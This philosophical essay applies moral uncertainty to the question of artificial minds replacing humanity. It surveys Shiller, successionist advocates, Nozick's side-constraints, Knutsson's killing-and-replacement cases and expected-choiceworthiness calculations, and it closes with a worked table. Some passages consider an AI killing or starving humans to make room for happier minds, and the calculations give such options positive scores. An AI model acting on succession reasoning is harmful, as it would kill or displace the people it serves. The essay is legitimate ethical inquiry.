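# Moral uncertainty about replacing humanity: weighing impartial value against rights and special obligations

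## The choice over replacing humanity and the two kinds of moral view

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts. A person can know exactly what each option would bring about and still not know which to choose, because they find two incompatible moral theories partly credible. Whether artificial minds should one day replace humanity is a question of this sort. Some moral views compare the total value of the lives in each outcome, so if AI minds would live better lives than people do, or many more of them, a world of AI minds contains more of what matters. Other views hold that no such total can justify killing or pushing aside the people already here, or that people owe something to their own kind that they do not owe to strangers, however happy the strangers. Many thoughtful people find some truth in both kinds of view, and it is far from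 obvious what they ought to do.

### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) carefully defends replacing humanity with artificial minds. Shiller assumes that humans will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that the builders will find it comparatively easy to leave out the defects that evolution left in us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. The assumption about consciousness matters most, because the argument would fail if the machines behaved like happy people but felt nothing. Shiller admits that he cannot properly defend this assumption in the paper.

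Under his moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves, even if this changes who those future beings are. The last clause matters because replacement brings one population into existence instead of another, so it makes no particular future person better off.

Most people already accept that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, and Shiller argues from this to the principle. With climate change, our choices about energy affect who meets whom and which children they have, so many of the people who will suffer from a warmer world would never have existed without those choices. If their lives are worth living, it is hard for them to complain that we made them worse off. Most of us still think the pollution is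 wrong, and the reason must then be that we are choosing a lower overall level of well-being over a higher one. Shiller doubts that anyone can condemn this choice while staying neutral about the chance to raise the level. He considers the reply that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but thinks the distinction is suspect. He adds that nearly every policy with large effects on the far future does some harm, so if we prohibited harm and gave no weight to benefits, we would have to reject policies that are good on the whole.

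Shiller's remaining premises are that human lives fall well below the best possible, and that the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could instead sustain artificial creatures who live better, probably in greater numbers. Shiller concludes that once we can design such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the resources.

He answers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives life its depth. He replies that designers could build in whatever imperfections help, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced the right amount. That seems correct. The second is that we should improve humans instead. He replies that human bodies are hard to repair and expensive to feed, but this is partly a forecast about medicine and could turn out wrong. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be far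 more varied, and that we could still keep a token number of humans in small communities. This last reply is a large concession, because if small human communities may stay, the argument supports only a very lopsided division of resources, not extinction.

Shiller's proposal is also more limited than his title suggests. He has in mind a last human generation whose successors are artificial, or a gradual decline in which each human generation is much smaller than the one before. He does not defend forcing the change on living people, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to do this, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit us to refuse. Much of this restraint comes from his qualification "at comparatively low cost to ourselves". Without it, a view that simply adds up everyone's well-being can support far more drastic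 forms of replacement, because it treats the deaths of some eight billion people as one more loss in the total, perhaps a small one compared with the whole of the future.

### Advocates of succession in 2025 and 2026

Since 2017 the idea has spread from a bioethics journal into the AI industry, where its supporters tend to argue for it less fully than Shiller did. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no government gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things gain resources and power over time. If all four claims are true, succession will happen, but they don't establish whether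 it would be good, and Sutton himself allowed that some versions would be bad.

Sutton welcomes it for a separate reason. He told Patel that, from "the point of view of the universe", the arrival of designed minds is a great transition, comparable to the appearance of stars, planets and life. In the abstract of his February lecture, *The future of AI* (2026), he recommends embracing this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The phrase about the universe echoes the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who used it for impartial concern with everyone's good, but Sutton seems to admire the scale of the event more than anyone's well-being.

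Sutton also told Patel that people should change voluntarily and that nobody should impose change on them. This fits poorly with his answer when the author David A. Price asked whether he would be at peace with it if AIs decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts Price's October 2025 essay for the *Wall Street Journal*.

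The movement's best-known phrase, "worthy successor", comes from the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella. He thinks the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it determine the future of life in our place. About 100 guests attended his San Francisco symposium on the idea, according to a June 2025 *Wired* article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella means "worthy" as a condition, and when the journalist Robert Wright (2026) interviewed him in January, in *AI After Us*, they discussed the traits a successor must have and the kinds of succession to avoid. The cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, appears in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast. According to the episode's description, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a more diverse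 future, not to lose our species.

Elon Musk gave the subject a much larger audience on 5 October 2026 with a post that described spreading superintelligence to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. The post is also compatible with humans surviving the launch of superintelligence.

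It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun lists belief in a worthy successor among the motives of people who build frontier AI, along with optimism for humanity and a sense that the technology is coming regardless. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) says in *Handing over humanity* that she has overheard people in San Francisco say it might be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she does not think this view is common.

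Some of the difficulty comes from the label "AI successionists." The journalist Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), applied it to people who see AI as our rightful heir and would hand it the world even if we went extinct. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that her definition leaves out a larger group of people who reject succession by AI but still want posthumans to replace our biological species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

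Under a separate proposal, handover, humanity survives and lets AI direct its future. Handover has more support than succession. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community favours it, though Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has rejected the idea. The reasoning for handover can resemble that for succession. An essay from the research group Forethought argues that a world in which AI locked in roughly our current values would probably miss almost all the value it could have had.

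### Amounts of value and prohibitions

Much of the moral case for succession relies on aggregative impartialism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the greatest total value, whoever or whatever enjoys it. The view is aggregative because it adds up value across individuals, and impartial because a given amount of happiness counts the same in a person, a whale or a computer. Some arguments for artificial successors don't rely on this view. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that our own lives would mean more if human-like lives carried on after we die, and that artificial offspring could help secure this. His argument supports creating successors but gives little reason to let them replace us.

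Side-constraints and special obligations can both count against doing what produces the most impartial value. A side-constraint is a prohibition on a type of act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when breaking it would have better results or would prevent more acts of the same type. It is absolute if no amount of good can override it. A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular others because of their relation to them, such as a parent's duty to a child or, perhaps, a human's duty to fellow humans. Both are agent-relative, which means that the content of the duty refers to the person who has it. For example, "I must not kill" conflicts with "let there be as few killings as possible" when my killing one person would prevent five other killings. Philosophers disagree about how far such duties extend, and in particular about whether they count against a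 peaceful and voluntary end to humanity.

Someone who is unsure which of these views is true can have a credence in each, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences alone do not settle what to do, as a medical case from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows. Jill, a doctor, can give her patient drug A, which will relieve a skin complaint without fully curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and she cannot tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* scores a perfect cure at 100, partial relief at 90 and death at −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each averages 0, while A is worth 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug available. Choosing the drug most likely to be best would mean prescribing B or C and risking the patient's death.

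Jill is unsure only about the facts, and every possible outcome for her patient can be measured on a single scale. When the uncertainty is about morality itself, philosophers use choiceworthiness, which is how strong the reasons for an option are, all things considered, according to a given moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this score need not measure how good an outcome is, so in principle it could also reflect a duty. Whether a theory provides a usable score depends on its structure, and each structure that matters here can be illustrated with an example from sport.

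An ordinal theory ranks the options but gives no meaning to the size of the gaps between them, like a list of finishing positions in a race. A cardinal theory also lets us compare the gaps, as a list of finishing times does. A theory with lexical priority ranks options by one consideration and uses a second only to break ties, so no amount of the second can make up for a shortfall in the first. The usual Olympic medal table works this way, ranking countries by gold medals first, then by silver.

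Someone with credence in aggregative impartialism, constraints and special obligations gets a different kind of answer from each. Aggregative impartialism is naturally cardinal. It assigns an amount of value to each option, so one loss can be a hundred times as large as another. A constraint, taken at face value, only classifies acts as forbidden or permitted. An absolute constraint is usually lexical, meaning that avoiding the forbidden act comes before every other consideration. Special obligations often give little more than a ranking.

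Even two cardinal theories might lack a common unit, because ten points on one need not equal ten points on the other. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. A bare prohibition raises a more basic problem, because it assigns no points to convert.

### The worked case

Suppose an agent must choose among four options called Kill, Fade, Share and Keep. The agent has 60% credence in Impartial, a form of aggregative impartialism; 25% in Constraint, which forbids killing innocent people; and 15% in Obligation, on which humans have special duties to humanity.

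| Option | What happens | Impartial (60%) | Constraint (25%) | Obligation (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | The agent has all humans killed, and AI minds replace them | 100 | Forbidden | 4th |
| Fade | Humans choose to have no more children, and AI minds inherit | 99.99 | Permitted | 3rd |
| Share | Humans keep 1% of resources, and AI minds get the rest | 99 | Permitted | 2nd |
| Keep | Humans create no successors | 0 | Permitted | 1st |

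The numbers are illustrative and not based on any survey or estimate. The agent is uncertain only about morality. In every option with successors, the AI minds are conscious and flourish, as Shiller assumes, and each option turns out exactly as the table describes.

Keep scores 0 on the Impartial scale because it is the worst of the four options by that measure, but a future under Keep could still contain a great many good human lives. Let *H* be the value of that future and *A* the larger value of one that belongs wholly to AI minds. If value rises in proportion to resources, Share is worth 0.99*A* + 0.01*H*, which is 99% of the way from *H* to *A*, so it scores 99 whatever the values of *H* and *A*. Fade ends with the same population as Kill, and its only disadvantage on this scale is the delay while the last human generation lives out its life. The loss from that delay is stipulated to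 be one ten-thousandth of the difference between *H* and *A*.

The most artificial feature of the case is that Impartial ranks Kill first. Killing everyone would cause enormous suffering, might fail, and might start a war that wrecked the future it was supposed to bring about. An impartialist who considered these problems could easily prefer Fade, as Shiller does in his own proposal. The case assumes these problems away, and assumes that losing the victims' remaining years is a smaller loss than delay, so that the additive view and the prohibition conflict.

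Constraint forbids Kill and ranks the other three options equally. The table does not show whether this prohibition is absolute or only very strong, and the difference will matter a great deal. Obligation ranks the options from best to worst as Keep, Share, Fade and Kill, but the ranking does not show how much worse each option is than the one before it.

An agent who tried to use Jill's method could not complete the first row, Kill. Impartial contributes 0.6 × 100 = 60 to Kill's score. The agent must then add 0.25 times Kill's score under Constraint and 0.15 times its score under Obligation, but neither score exists. Constraint only forbids Kill, and Obligation only ranks it fourth.

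## What rights and special obligations forbid

Kill has no score under Constraint because people who accept a prohibition on killing don't think of it as a view about how much killing the world contains. The philosopher Robert Nozick gives the best-known statement of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

### Constraints and goals

Nozick begins with a theory that he thinks gives rights the wrong role. He calls it a "utilitarianism of rights" because it replaces the utilitarian goal of maximizing happiness with that of minimizing rights violations, with extra weight on the serious ones. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which is about to rampage through part of a town, and an official can calm it by punishing a man she knows to be innocent. She would violate one person's rights but stop the mob from violating many people's. Since this would lower the weighted total of violations,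 a utilitarian of rights must tell her to punish him.

A side-constraint forbids the official to kill or frame an innocent person, even to stop a mob from killing five others. Nozick's formula for a view that has both constraints and a goal is to choose, among the acts that do not violate the constraints, the one that best achieves the goal. The official can therefore make it her goal to prevent killings and pursue it by every permitted means. If she refuses to kill or frame the innocent person and the mob kills the five, the mob, not the official, has violated their rights.

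Nozick admits that it can look irrational to treat rights violations as terrible yet forbid a violation that would minimise their total. He answers that people are separate from one another, and concludes that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others." I may put up with pain at the dentist for the sake of my teeth, because the person who suffers is the person who benefits. When we sacrifice one person for others, we use that person for other people's benefit, and there is no larger being who bears the loss and receives the gain.

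This can't be the whole explanation, because the mob's five victims are also separate people, each with only one life. Defenders of constraints need a further claim about agency. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes one in *Duty and Doubt*, where he writes that you must attend to your own wrongdoing "first and foremost". Critics can reply that it is unattractive to be concerned with your own innocence while other people die.

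The separateness of persons might also show only that rights weigh a great deal. According to *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Nozick slides from the claim that rights limit us "to some extent" to the claim that they do so "entirely". Nozick says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether we may violate a constraint to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". His defence therefore leaves open whether the constraint in the worked case is absolute.

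The constraint is in one way easier to defend in Kill than in the mob case. The official in the mob case could at least say that she was rescuing people from murder, but an agent who orders Kill rescues nobody, and the benefits go to beings who do not yet exist.

### Killing people to make room for happier ones

Nozick also asks whether we may kill someone if we immediately create another person who will be just as happy as the victim would have been. Total happiness stays the same, so a utilitarian will find it hard to say what is wrong with the killing. Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, applies the question to everyone at once, as Dale Jamieson had done in 1984. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans and replace them with other sentient beings, such as sentient machines, which would increase total well-being, perhaps only slightly. Traditional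 utilitarianism implies that this would be right. It implies the same in Suboptimal Paradise, where the people to be killed live in a world with no suffering.

Knutsson is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. Many philosophers reject this view because it seems to recommend destroying the world, but Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarians have a problem at least as bad. He is not defending rights, but a defender of rights can use his cases too, and can say that they all involve the same simple wrong, which is that someone kills people who have not agreed to die.

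Some utilitarians might accept the conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, thinks we should step down in favour of wiser and happier beings, and imagines a starry sky in which each light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson allows that Tännsjö may have only a peaceful and gradual replacement in mind, but finds the vision unconvincing as a defence of killing. The killings that seem least objectionable prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker or a vet puts down a badly injured animal. Adding happy beings does not seem like a good enough reason to kill. That seems right, and one can agree without accepting negative utilitarianism.

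A more common response is that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. The plan might fail, and utilitarians usually gain more from compromise than from conflict. Knutsson agrees that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly best by utilitarian standards. However, this response makes everyone's safety depend on a forecast of what would have the best results, and he thinks that forecast could one day change if someone became confident enough in an AI's values.

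He pressed the point in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, with the example of a totalitarian leader so powerful that he can ignore what everyone else wants. A participant named Carl replied that the rest of us have reason to keep such people out of power. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the leader would be acting wrongly. Carl's explanation was contractarian, based on terms people could agree to live by, and he thought this objection greatly outweighed the utilitarian case.

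Utilitarians can also recommend that we train ourselves to follow rules against killing, since this may have better results than working out the consequences each time. Knutsson replies that, on this theory, killing everyone would still be right whenever it had the best results. He adds that if utilitarians should ever calculate, they should do so when the stakes are enormous. The worked case removes the practical obstacles, so an agent who is certain of Impartial has to accept Kill.

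Another participant in the forum discussion imagined that almost all humans became utilitarians, settled the universe, learned how to replace themselves with happier beings and chose to do so. He found this voluntary replacement much less repugnant, because they would be acting on their own beliefs and not necessarily harming anyone else. His reaction suggests that much of the horror of Suboptimal Earth comes from the killing and the lack of consent, and less from the disappearance of humans.

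### Five routes to replacement

Rights apply to what people do to one another, so whether replacement violates them depends on how it comes about.

Of the ways to replace humanity, killing people most clearly violates rights. The person who orders the killing violates every victim's right, and so does any AI that knowingly carries out the order. Nozick's principle rules out sacrificing people "without their consent", so on his view an informed volunteer could perhaps waive the right. But each person can waive only their own right. If 99% of eight billion people voted for Kill, it would still be impermissible to kill the other 80 million, and young children cannot consent at all.

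Taking land or resources can also amount to killing. Knutsson describes an AI that pursues its goals on a cosmic scale and uses so many resources that humans starve. Whoever directs such a system kills those people, just as someone who orders a massacre does. If the humans survive but lose their homes, the takers violate their rights against force and theft, which the owners could waive by freely selling or giving away the land. When AI minds settle a distant star that no human has claimed, a victim is much harder to identify.

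Constraint permits Share, where humans keep 1% of resources, because the worked case defines Constraint as forbidding only killing. A broader theory of rights would permit Share only if the other 99% were unclaimed or their owners gave them up willingly.

Developers might instead build a system they foresee will kill people, without wanting anyone to die. Lazar argues that we should judge an act partly by the information the agent had. If a firefighter starts a controlled burn despite a reliable forecast that the wind will turn towards town, she probably acts wrongly, even though she doesn't control the wind. Developers who expect their system to kill are in a similar position. The system may be responsible for its own choices, but that does not excuse developers who knew what it would do when they created it.

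It is hard to say how likely deaths must be before rights forbid an action, since people may drive on trivial errands even though this imposes a small risk of death on strangers. The question is especially awkward if rights are absolute constraints. Consent is also a difficulty, because developers can accept a risk to their own lives but cannot accept one on everyone else's behalf.

Decline is different because humanity could dwindle without anyone attacking it. Suppose many people want children but cannot have them without help, and nobody helps. Defenders of rights disagree about this case. Nozick describes a libertarian view on which I do not violate your rights by failing to give you things you badly need. Lazar's list of typical deontological commitments includes duties to aid, though these are less demanding than duties not to harm. On that list, people who could easily help but do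 not may wrong those who want children. If people do not want children, there is no unmet need and nobody has a complaint.

That leaves voluntary childlessness, which is how replacement happens in Fade. Nobody dies early, so it doesn't violate the right not to be killed. The obvious candidates for who else might have a complaint are the humans who will never be born and the last people to be born.

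In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek dispute the assumption, made by the philosophers Johann Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, that non-existence cannot harm merely possible people and that such people have no claim to be created. Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, the complaint that possible humans would go uncreated is a weak argument against Fade, because it could also apply to possible AI minds, which Keep would leave uncreated. If there are more possible AI minds than possible humans, or their lives would be better, the complaint could even favour Fade.

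The last generation has a stronger case. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer or die, and there would be psychological trauma. She is a contractualist, and contractualists judge an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. She argues that only the last two reasons count by this test. In Fade nobody is killed, but people might still grieve as schools closed and towns emptied. Their complaint would be weak if everyone had freely chosen the outcome and much stronger if some had wanted grandchildren, though nobody has a right to have other people reproduce.

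The choice would have to be informed as well as free. Nozick says that I am using you if you would have refused to deal with me had you known my purpose, even if you gained from the deal. A government that persuaded people to stay childless while hiding its plan to replace them would wrong them in this way. The worked case involves no such deception, so Fade violates nobody's rights.

### What humans might owe to humanity

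Under Obligation, Fade still ranks third, below Share and Keep. Nina Panickssery explains her opposition to succession by AI by comparing humanity to a family. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she would not have them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value on which only biological humans count, but she objects that successionists reject any preference for our own kind. She can accept very gradual change, as long as each generation grows out of the one before it and endorses the process.

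One objection is that a preference may be deeply rooted in our biology without being good. Many of us also have an urge to hurt people who oppose us, and we try to suppress it. But most people who think carefully about love for their family still endorse it, which is not true of vindictiveness. A bigger problem is that Panickssery's example is about doing something terrible to one's relatives. If my brothers and sisters all decided to have no children, I might be sad, but it's not clear that any of us would have failed in a duty to the others. So the comparison works well against Kill but much less well against Fade.

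The philosopher Bernard Williams appeals to loyalty in his posthumously published essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagines benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies and want to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Then he imagines them concluding, from long study of our history, that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. A person who wanted to judge only by principles that every rational being could share might have to agree, and she could not be sure that any reluctance she felt wasn't one more prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

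He answers that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have. We use it whenever we give someone special consideration because they are human, and we have never had to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply. In the story, people with this loyalty have something to resist because the aliens want to remove us, but under Fade nobody resists because everyone has agreed.

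How strongly Obligation counts against Fade depends on whom we owe the obligation to. If each of us owes it to other living humans, they can release us, and a unanimous decision to have no children breaks no duty. Fade is wrong on this view only if we owe the duty to someone who cannot release us. That might be the dead, who worked and made sacrifices for a future they expected to go on, or humanity as something more than its present members.

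Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) supports the second possibility by arguing that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake, as natural wonders and great works of art are. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, places Frick among those who emphasise conserving valuable things that already exist. People alive today cannot cancel this kind of reason to preserve humanity by agreeing among themselves, just as the owners of a medieval cathedral cannot make its demolition harmless by voting for it.

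This is the best of the three arguments against Fade, but it does not strictly describe a special obligation. If humanity is valuable in the way a cathedral is, a visitor from another planet would also have a reason to preserve it. Conserving humanity requires only that humans continue to exist, so the argument gives a strong reason to prefer Share to Fade but almost none to prefer Keep to Share. Someone who ranks Keep first must also think that humans are owed more than survival.

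It is also unclear what has to survive. Frick imagines successive human generations, each starting from scratch, unaware that the previous one existed. *'Humanity'*, a paper on the meaning of the term, quotes his verdict that the species survives but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Conversely, if memory and culture make up much of what is valuable in humanity, AI heirs who kept our languages, sciences and music alive would preserve a good part of it, and Fade would destroy less than it seems to.

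### The charge of speciesism

The philosopher Peter Singer rejects any preference for humans as such. He thinks "she is human" is no better a reason than "he is white", and that what matters is whether an individual has properties such as self-awareness and rationality.

Williams replies that preferring humans does not imply that they matter more to the universe. He thinks nothing matters to the universe, and that humans are more important to us. He also denies that the preference works like racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely cited race alone and instead made false claims about intelligence or character. But when we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking for further reasons.

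Williams then considers the impartial observer whom utilitarians often use as a model, who takes on all the world's suffering equally. He thinks that sharing this view for even a few seconds would be a nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. This outcome resembles Knutsson's cases, although the argument works best against utilitarians who care only about suffering.

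*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of university teaching notes, raises the objection that partiality needs a justification and that some group loyalties are good while others are not. The notes add that one can criticise the preference for humans without taking the universe's point of view, since people who side with animals do so as humans. Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams underestimates how similar favouring humans is to racism. Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams against both Savulescu and Singer. Williams accepts that people can argue about the merits of any group loyalty, so he shows that loyalty to humanity is coherent but not how much it should count.

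Part of Williams's case against the comparison with racism does not extend to AI minds. He says that animals cannot argue with us, so the only question for us is how to treat them, whereas a white man who thought of women or people of colour in this way would already be prejudiced. The AI minds in the worked case could argue, make claims and have loyalties of their own. Williams says of his aliens that anyone who thought it was just a question of how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. Loyalty might justify humans in refusing to be displaced, or at least permit them to favour their own kind, but it does not let them ignore what the AI minds have to say.

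### Whether rights belong to humans or to persons

Constraints need not depend on species. Lazar gives moral status to beings with sufficiently advanced rational and moral capacities, and derives their rights from that status. Nozick considers rationality, free will and moral agency, and adds the ability to guide one's life by an overall idea of what it should be. He suspects this ability matters because it lets a being give its life meaning, though he admits he has not shown why constraints should protect a meaningful life. An AI mind could have all these traits. If it did, and if rights depend on them, the same prohibition that protects us from Kill would forbid us to kill it for its share of the resources or force it to work for us.

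A company that builds AI persons for forced labour could not justify doing so by saying that these persons owe it their existence. Nozick imagines a couple who have reached a legal limit on children and propose to have one more, on condition that they may kill it at the age of three. They point out that the child would otherwise never live. Nozick replies that once a person exists, they have claims, even against people who created them in order to violate those claims. His reply applies equally to the company.

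The case is harder if the company designs them to enjoy the work. Nozick asks whether it would be all right to breed natural slaves who were content with their lot, and leaves the question open. Their consent would not settle it, because their makers would also have designed their willingness to consent.

Constraint still permits Keep, because a mind that nobody creates has no rights to violate. But once AI persons exist, humans who regretted Share and destroyed them to return to Keep would commit the same wrong as in Kill. Constraint would also protect the first AI minds from being killed to make room for even happier ones. Suboptimal Paradise shows that Impartial would not protect them.

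It remains doubtful whether constraints protect us from beings who are far above us. Nozick distinguishes beings whom nobody may sacrifice for anyone from beings whom others may sacrifice only for the sake of something higher. He asks whether humans, whom we usually place in the first group, might belong in the second. He imagines visitors who have passed through all our stages of moral development and then fourteen more. They say they can see from there that it is right to sacrifice us for their well-being, but they cannot explain their reasoning to creatures as primitive as we are. He notes that later stages need not be better, and gives senility as an example.

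If separateness is what makes sacrifice wrong, we have a good reason to resist the visitors, because the victim loses the only life they have however superior the beneficiary is. But Nozick also sees that an absolute constraint and a hierarchy with humans on the second level give the same verdict in every case people have faced, because we have never met a higher being. Our confidence that murder is wrong comes from cases among humans, so we cannot use it to determine which of the two views we hold. The two views give different verdicts on Kill if the AI minds count as higher beings. The agent's 25% credence in Constraint must therefore be credence that it is wrong to kill innocent humans even for the sake of such minds, and someone nearly certain that murder is wrong could reasonably be much less sure of that.

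## Giving constraints a number: maximising expected choiceworthiness

To weigh a 25% credence in Constraint against a 60% credence in Impartial, the agent could try to supply the scores that Jill's method needs. This means deciding how bad Kill is under Constraint, on the same scale that Impartial uses for value, and doing the same for every option under Obligation. The agent can then multiply each score by the credence in the theory it comes from, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. For an option *A*, the total is

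EC(*A*) = *c*₁ × *CW*₁(*A*) + *c*₂ × *CW*₂(*A*) + …

where *c*₁ is the agent's credence in theory 1 and *CW*₁(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of *A* according to that theory.

### Moral doubt and factual doubt

The philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend MEC at book length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that we should handle moral uncertainty the way we handle uncertainty about facts. Under standard decision theory, when we are unsure what a drug will do, we should average over the possibilities, and the same method applies whether our doubt concerns biology, history or the weather. They argue that it would be arbitrary to use a different method for doubts about morality.

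MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories even if moral truths could not have been otherwise. They compare this to asking whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. The answer isn't a matter of chance, but someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

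People also can't always tell which kind of doubt they have. In another of the book's examples, Sophie is sure that she should not eat a person but wonders whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If factual and moral doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to classify her uncertainty before deciding what to eat. Doubts about AI minds are often mixed in the same way. Someone who hesitates to call a machine a person may not know whether she doubts that it is conscious or that consciousness is enough to make it a person.

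MEC also takes the size of the stakes into account. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a view on which it is slightly wrong not to harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others, and 49% credence in a view on which doing the harm is gravely wrong. It seems reckless to do the harm because of a difference of two percentage points. In the worked case, an agent who followed the most credible theory would choose Kill over Fade for a gain of one hundredth of a point.

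These arguments are persuasive about how to use scores once we have them, but they don't cover how to turn a prohibition into a score. MacAskill and colleagues also recommend plain MEC only when we can compare differences in choiceworthiness across theories.

### Turning a prohibition into a penalty

Consequentialising means rewriting a theory of duties as a ranking of outcomes, by describing each outcome fully enough to include who did what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome's score can then depend on who the agent is, which the usual forms of consequentialism do not allow.

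Suppose that, from the point of view of the official who faces the mob, each killing by the mob scores −1 and each killing she commits herself scores −10. Having the innocent man executed then scores −10, while refusing scores −5 if the mob kills five people, so she should refuse. The penalty is agent-relative because another official would assign the −10 to his own killings rather than hers.

Colyvan, Cox and Steele explored this approach in a 2010 paper, *Modelling the Moral Dimension of Decisions*. According to Lazar, they assumed standard decision theory and asked whether its scores could represent duty-based theories. Lazar thinks that agent-relative reasons let decision theory capture both constraints and special duties.

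He also argues that people who believe in constraints need the reasons behind them to be comparable with other reasons. Suppose setting off a bomb would save a national park from mining but kill an innocent person, and the killing can't be compared with the beauty of the park. Then we can't compare the park with a 1% risk of the killing either. If we could say that the park matters more than that small risk, we could gradually raise the risk until the two were about equal, and then we would know how the killing compares with the park. Since many ordinary choices carry some small risk of killing someone, we would hardly be able to choose anything.

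But a finite penalty turns a constraint into something that enough deaths can outweigh. If the mob were about to kill eleven people, the official's scores would be −10 for the execution and −11 for refusing, and she would have to execute the man. A larger penalty only raises the number of victims at which this happens. Nozick left open whether a catastrophe can justify breaking a constraint, and a finite penalty may suit people who think it can, but an absolute constraint would need an infinite penalty.

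The penalty also leaves out Nozick's reason for the prohibition, the separateness of persons, because MEC subtracts the wrong done to the victims from the benefits to AI minds and bases the choice on the difference. That reason also matters for the size of the penalty. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) proposes that we compare theories by their content, including the claims that underlie and explain their verdicts. If that is right, an agent who records only that Constraint forbids Kill, and not why, has thrown away information that would help to decide how large the penalty should be.

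Another objection comes from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, who argues against what he calls the multiplicative model, on which a reason counts in proportion to its probability. Lazar describes an alternative that relies on what people believe outright. A jury, for example, convicts if it believes beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant is guilty, rather than convicting in proportion to the strength of the evidence. MEC, by contrast, turns a 25% credence in a penalty of −100 into a penalty of −25, the same penalty it would give to a certain wrong a quarter as serious.

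Lazar replies that rules with thresholds depend on how we happen to divide up the possibilities. If we may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%, we can split a serious danger into many small ones and ignore them all. He adds that we can reach any verdict we like by changing only the scores, not the multiplication. He is writing about factual risk, but his reply applies equally well to moral theories, because we could divide Constraint into a hundred slightly different versions. The reply shows that the multiplicative rule is flexible, but it doesn't help us choose the scores.

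### Working the case

Let Constraint give Kill −100 and every other option 0. Let Obligation give Kill −60, Fade −50, Share −1 and Keep 0. These numbers match each theory's verdicts but are otherwise stipulated.

| Option | Impartial (× 0.6) | Constraint (× 0.25) | Obligation (× 0.15) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 60 | −25 | −9 | 26 |
| Fade | 59.99 | 0 | −7.5 | 52.5 |
| Share | 59.4 | 0 | −0.15 | 59.25 |
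| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

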